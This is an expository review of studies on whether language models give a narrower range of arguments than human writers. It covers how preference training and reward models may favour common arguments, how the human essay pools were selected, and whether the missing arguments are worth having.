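If models from different companies agree, it may be because they are trained in similar ways. They learn from similar text, and most then go through similar further training. In this later stage, developers first train the model on examples of good answers to instructions. Next comes preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kinds more probable. Developers often do this with a reward model, a program that has learned to predict the preferences and scores each answer.

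A simple calculation shows how this could reduce variety. One common method tries to raise the average score without moving the model too far from its earlier behaviour. If the training succeeds perfectly, each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × exp(score ÷ β)

where a smaller β lets the model move further. Suppose that 60% of a model's essays make a common argument and 40% make rarer ones, and that the common argument scores 1 point higher. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the common argument by e², or about 7.4, and its share rises from 60% to 92%. If both kinds of argument score the same, their shares do not change. The method therefore narrows the range of arguments only if the scores favour some arguments over others.

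Comparisons of models before and after further training give some support to this explanation. For example, Padmakumar and He found a small difference between essays written with GPT-3 and essays written with InstructGPT. But OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on both examples of good answers and human feedback, so the difference could come from either.

The original Llama's GRE essays were more varied than those of Vicuna and Koala, which are versions of Llama with further training. But Llama's essays scored an average of only 1.82 out of 6, so much of that variety may just be bad writing. Vicuna and Koala are also a weak test of preference training, because their developers trained them mainly on example conversations. Many of those conversations were with ChatGPT, so the models may have learned to imitate ChatGPT's habits.

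Wu and colleagues tested Llama 2 with and without the training that turns it into a chat model, and concluded that this training probably causes much of the lost variety. They suggest that it rewards qualities people like, such as correct and efficient code, but that a similar preference for positive answers also affects reviews, which should not all be positive. This is plausible, but chat training combines training on example answers with training on people's preferences, so comparing the two versions cannot show which stage was responsible.

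Wright and colleagues found a trend toward more varied claims in newer models, which makes it harder to accept that preference training always reduces variety. But developers have also changed much else, including the text that models learn from, and those changes could have made up for any loss. All 27 models had been trained on instructions, so the study cannot compare them with versions that lacked this training.

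### What scoring programs prefer

Kim and colleagues tested part of this explanation directly by checking whether six programs that score answers favor common arguments. Three were reward models, two trained on general human preferences and one on preferences about creative writing. The other three used Gemini 3.5 Flash as a judge, each with a different prompt. In two of these, it chose the better of two essays, and in the third it rated 15 aspects of argument quality.

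In 102 newspaper debates, the researchers compared essays that shared their main argument with another essay in the same pool to essays whose main argument was unique. They did this separately for human essays and for model essays written under diversity prompting. In a second test, they compared human essays with default model essays that made an equivalent main argument, using 550 pairs from 140 debates. The table shows the percentage of debates in which each scoring program favoured the shared argument in the first test and the model's essay in the second.

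| Scoring program | Shared argument favoured, human essays | Shared argument favoured, model essays | Model essay favoured when the argument is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (general preferences) | 74.7% | 72.3% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (general preferences) | 67.0% | 66.3% | 100% |
| MT-Bench judge | 64.3% | 69.4% | 89.3% |
| WildBench judge | 70.3% | 64.0% | 89.5% |
| Argument-quality judge | 62.0% | 63.7% | 96.2% |
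| Creative-writing reward model | 59.3% (not significant) | 61.8% | 50.7% (not significant) |

All six programs favoured shared arguments in both groups, and 11 of the 12 results were statistically significant. The pattern also appeared among human essays, so it was not just a preference for the way models write. The two general reward models still favoured shared arguments when they scored only a one-sentence summary of each argument, so differences in style between the full essays are a less likely explanation.

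The preference was moderate, however, and essays with unique arguments still won in a quarter to two-fifths of the debates. Five of the six programs had a much stronger preference for model essays over human essays that made the same argument. Training on scores like these would push models harder towards a particular way of writing than towards common arguments. The percentages do not give the size of the difference in scores, so they cannot be used in the formula above to predict how much variety a model would lose.

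Shared arguments may also be better answers. In the cleanliness debate, an essay that says Americans should relax a little answers the question more directly than one about religious purification rituals, so a judge looking for relevance could reasonably prefer it. The researchers did not ask people to compare the same essays, so it is unclear whether the programs rate unusual arguments lower than human readers would.

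Jiang and colleagues examined how well such programs reflect people's judgments, using 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of responses to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models and language-model judges matched the human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even if the responses were of similar quality overall. A model trained on scores from these programs might therefore stop producing answers that some readers like very much and others do not, which probably include many unusual arguments.

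Kim and colleagues raise preference training only as a possible explanation for the agreement among the five models, and these results don't show that it was the cause. They used publicly available scoring programs, and the companies may have trained their models with very different ones. Common arguments also appear more often in the text models are first trained on, so a model could produce them more often even before preference training. The scoring programs are themselves built on language models and may score common arguments higher for the same reason.

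A better test would use one model saved after each stage of its training. Researchers could collect many essays from every stage, using the same questions and temperature, and compare how many different main arguments each stage's essays contain. The earliest version might need a different prompt, such as the headline and first line of an opinion column, because it has not learned to follow instructions. People would have to remove incoherent essays before counting the arguments.

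## What the human pool can and cannot stand for

Every comparison so far has used human essays as the yardstick. In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of human main arguments were unique in samples of up to five, compared with 3.4% of the models'. That result describes one collection of essays. The broader claim, that models offer a narrower range of argument than people do, follows only if five other things are true:

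- The human writers represent people in general.
- Essays from a few models are a fair comparison with essays from many people.
- Neither the age of the human essays nor the models' training data explains the gap.
- People really wrote the human essays.
- The arguments that models leave out are worth having.

The claims about who the writers represent and what the missing arguments are worth are the hardest to defend.

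### How editors chose the writers

According to the description on the debate page (The New York Times, 2017), readers could suggest experts for *Room for Debate*, but the newspaper issued the invitations. The description mentions knowledgeable contributors but not choosing people who disagree.

Editors probably valued disagreement anyway, since identical replies would add little. The Daily Northwestern's *Panelists discuss op ed pieces links between history journalism* (2012) quotes Sewell Chan, then the newspaper's deputy op-ed editor, saying his section approached experts and scholars "to find fresh viewpoints". He contrasted this with television programmes full of like-minded pundits. At the same event, the historian Deborah Cohen said that writing opinion pieces had taught her how much a good counterintuitive argument matters. Both were talking about opinion pages in general, so their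 remarks are only indirect evidence about the debates.

Even mild selection of this kind can raise the unique rate a great deal. Suppose that 70% of the people who might write about library fines would make the same popular argument, and the rest would each make a different one. In a random panel of five, about 31% of the arguments would be unique. Now suppose an editor invites people at random but accepts at most two with the popular argument. The unique rate rises to about 61%, close to the published figure, although the population's views are the same.

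Selection by editors is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. Even if everyone made one of just two equally common arguments, a random panel of five would have a unique rate of about 6%, which is still above the models' rate. Selection could explain the whole gap only if ordinary people had hardly more than one main argument between them on a typical question, which is hard to believe when the questions are contested. A rate of 30% or 40% for ordinary people is plausible, though.

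The panels also contain more agreement than they would if editors had chosen writers strictly for their differences. In Kim and colleagues' examples, four of the six writers on veganism argued that it may not suit everyone, because of individual health conditions, nutritional deficiencies and limited long-term evidence. Of the six who discussed salt shakers on restaurant tables, three defended the diner's right to season food and two defended the chef's. Thorne reports in *Academic Questions Authors in New York Times Peer Review Debate* that three people who had co-written an article about academic publishing all contributed to the same debate, on a disputed paper about extrasensory perception. Co-authors can disagree about a new question, but an editor who wanted the widest range of views would be unlikely to choose three from one article.

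The choice of whom to invite can also make a panel less varied than the public. GOOD's *The New York Times' White People Problem* criticizes a debate on rising wealth inequality in which all nine contributors were financial experts and none was a person of colour. Nine financial experts may well share arguments that a nurse or a shopkeeper would not make. The newspaper's panels could therefore overstate the variety of ordinary people's arguments on some questions and understate it on others.

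*Boston Review* has a narrower political outlook. In a letter for the magazine's fiftieth anniversary, its editors describe a commitment to "a radically more democratic and egalitarian society" and say that the forum grew out of their turn towards political argument in 1991. Boston Review's *Forums* lists writers, scholars and activists as participants. If most of them share the magazine's broad aims, the forums' high unique rate of 78.6% comes from people who agree on a good deal.

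The forums' format probably encourages variety, though. Each contributor replies to a lead essay, and Boston Review's *About* page describes the purpose as subjecting "bold arguments" to scrutiny. One lead essay argued that activism, not the university, transforms society. A reply might dispute its history, its view of students or its idea of activism, and each choice would give a different main argument. If the models received only the forum's question, they had no long text to argue with, as the human contributors did, and this could explain part of the gap in these forums.

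Editors can also choose a question that invites varied answers. Poetry Foundation's *Boston Review Wants More Critical Binaries* (2012) describes a feature for which the magazine's editors "cast a wide net and invited 18 poets", asking each to name the most significant, troubling or misunderstood pair of opposing terms in discussions of poetry. Eighteen poets would be unlikely to choose the same pair. The feature was about poetry rather than politics, but it shows how much the question can affect the variety of answers.

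GRE essays are the best answer to the worry that human essays vary because editors picked writers who disagree. Zhong and colleagues sampled 200 of them at random, and they were still among the least alike when measured by embeddings. However, embeddings measure how far apart essays are, not how many different arguments they make, and people applying to graduate school are not a cross-section of the public. Candidates also have a reason to choose a safe argument, since they want a good score and have only thirty minutes. Matching the main arguments across the 200 essays would show how much arguments vary when no editor has chosen the writers.

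Until someone does that, the 65.3% is best read as a figure for invited commentators. The models' typical arguments are much less varied than such a panel's. They are probably also less varied than a random group of people's, but we don't know by how much.

### One respondent asked many times

Someone asked to write ten essays about library fines would probably defend much the same view in all ten. That wouldn't make the person narrow-minded, and we couldn't use the essays to judge the range of opinion in their town. Essays from repeated calls to one model may seem just as uninformative.

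The main newspaper comparison partly avoids this objection because it compares up to five people with five models and counts one argument from each. But the models may have learned from much of the same text, so they may be less independent of one another than five strangers would be.

Calling the same model repeatedly is still the right test if the worry is that many people will use the same few models, because each user's request is another call. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this worry as a "displacement claim", a claim that model text is narrower than the human writing it will replace.

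How much variety a population would lose depends on how many writers take their argument from the model. In the invented population described earlier, 40% of people make one popular argument and each of the others makes a unique one. Suppose the model always makes the popular argument, and the people who take their argument from the model are a random selection.

| Writers who adopt the model's argument | Essays with the popular argument | Unique rate, sample size 5 |
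|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 65% |
| 10% | 46% | 58% |
| 50% | 70% | 31% |
| 90% | 94% | 6% |

If one writer in ten adopts the model's argument, the loss of variety is small and readers might not notice it. If half do, the unique rate falls by more than half. The models' rate of 3.4% is close to the extreme case, in which every writer accepts a model's typical answer.

Default prompting more closely resembles the behavior of users who have a question but no position. Many users write differently. Someone who already has an argument may ask only for help with the wording, or may reject the model's first suggestion. These users could still lose some variety in their supporting reasons, because when one model wrote for different people, it repeated reasons more often than the people themselves did. To estimate the effect on public debate, researchers would need to know how often people ask for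 an argument and how often they ask for help with one they already have.

### Age and training data

*Room for Debate* ended in 2018, according to Kim and colleagues, so its human essays are at least seven years older than the models' essays. The debate about cleanliness, for example, took place before the Covid-19 pandemic. People answering the same question today might write more about infection and less about advertising.

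That would change which arguments people make without necessarily reducing their number. The passage of time is a bigger problem if new evidence has settled a question, because people writing now might also converge on one answer. Kim and colleagues reduced this risk by removing questions with fast-changing answers, though they accept that subtler mismatches may remain. Asking a new group of people the old questions would show how much time matters.

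The original debates may also have been in the models' training data, which could make the models' arguments either more or less varied. A model that had memorized all nine essays on cleanliness would have nine arguments to draw on. But all five models might instead have learned to repeat the best-known essay on a question, in which case they would make the same argument.

Kim and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at the six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026. But for most of the models, few or none of these forums are known to be newer than the training data.

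| Model | Stated end of training data | Forums known to be later |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | January 2025 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 1, and 1 on the boundary |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Not disclosed | Unknown |

The forum is clearly newer than the model's training data in only eight of the 30 pairings of six forums with five models. The unique rate compares the models with each other, so one model that cannot have been trained on the forums is not enough for a clean test.

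In these six forums, 84.0% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'. In all 61 forums, the rates were 78.6% and 18.4%. Kim and colleagues describe the pattern as unchanged. The gap in the six forums is still large, at 48 percentage points, but it is 12 points smaller than in all 61 because the models' rate is nearly twice as high.

That increase could be due to chance. If the models made five different arguments in one forum instead of all making the same one, the average over six forums would rise by about 17 points, almost exactly the difference between 18.4% and 35.6%. The increase could also mean that having read the older forums made the models more alike. The check makes it unlikely that memory of the original discussions explains most of the gap, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

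Even a perfect version of this check would cover only the original discussions. A forum published in 2026 may revisit a dispute about democracy that people have written about for decades, and every model will have learned from some of that writing. Shared training data is probably one reason the models agree. That would explain the gap, but readers would still get similar arguments from different companies' products.

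### Whether people wrote the human essays

Schaeffer and colleagues set aside the crowdsourced responses they had collected because researchers can no longer assume that paid participants wrote their text themselves. They recommend that anyone collecting human responses include attention checks and verify where each response came from.

Model text hidden in the human pool would usually make that pool look more like the model pool. If half of the people in the invented population above submitted the model's popular argument, researchers would measure a human unique rate of 31% instead of 65%. Contamination is therefore a more serious problem for a study that finds no difference between people and models than for one that finds a large difference.

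Essays written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, such as the newspaper debates and the GRE essays from 2021, are less likely to contain text written by a language model. But older essays are also more likely to be in the models' training data, and their writers knew less about later events.

At least one model cannot have read the six recent *Boston Review* forums in training, but the contributors could have used a model to write their replies. Kim and colleagues cite a 2026 study of American newspapers whose title describes AI use as "widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed". The human unique rate of 84.0% gives no sign that model use narrowed these replies, but it cannot show that every contributor wrote unaided.

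Supervised writing would solve both problems. Researchers could write a new question, have people answer it in a room without phones or internet access, and give the models the same question on the same day. The experiment on the four-day week blocked copying between browser windows, which is a weaker safeguard because a participant can still read an answer from a phone and type it in.

### Whether the missing arguments are worth having

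An argument may be unusual because most people can see that it is wrong or irrelevant. Kim and colleagues say that they measured variety, not quality, and that their results do not show that human essays are more persuasive, accurate or preferable.

In a debate on whether corporate-funded research should be reduced, two of the four human writers argued that corporate money should not replace federal support, because industry depends on basic, high-risk research that needs public funding. No model made this argument, even when asked for variety. The argument is useful because it concerns which research would disappear without public funding, while the rest of the debate concentrates on whether company money distorts results. A reader could test it by tracing commercial products back to the research behind them, and it has a clear consequence for government budgets.

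The other argument comes from the debate over whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. One writer argued that rigid control of suburban life is futile and that grace and peace come from accepting its mess. This is a weak answer to the question because it gives no reason to think that people wash or disinfect too much, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would count against it. The essay itself may be a pleasure to read, and personal writing fares badly in a one-sentence summary.

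The weaker argument, about suburban mess, scores higher on these measures. It counts as unique because only one writer made it. The argument about research funding doesn't count as unique, because two of the four writers made it and the sample includes all four. Only the suburban mess argument counts toward the models' pooled coverage, too.

Some human arguments counted as missing from the models' essays are close to arguments those essays contain. In a debate on rebuilding coastal properties, all five models produced the argument that federal disaster spending should shift from reconstruction in high-risk areas to relocation and mitigation. None included one writer's proposal to reduce subsidies and change land-use policies to limit development in the same areas. That proposal adds a measure, but someone who had read the models' argument would already know most of it.

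As in the debate on national parks, models sometimes made an obvious argument that the human writers had left out. Three of the five models argued for removing salt shakers because people would eat less sodium, but none of the six human writers made that their main argument.

The best reply to the objection about quality is that readers can reject a weak argument they have read, but cannot consider an argument they never see. If models consistently leave out unusual arguments, they will leave out some good ones along with the bad, as they did with research funding. So there is reason to value variety even before anyone has ranked the arguments. But someone with time for five essays may learn more from two good arguments explained well than from five arguments of which three are poor.

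To find out what readers lose because of the gap, researchers could show people the most common arguments on a question, then ask whether each further argument adds something they would want to know before deciding. The raters should not know whether a person or a model wrote each argument. The scoring programs rate shared arguments higher, but those ratings can't replace this test because the programs score essays one at a time or in pairs, without measuring what each essay adds to the arguments a reader has already seen.
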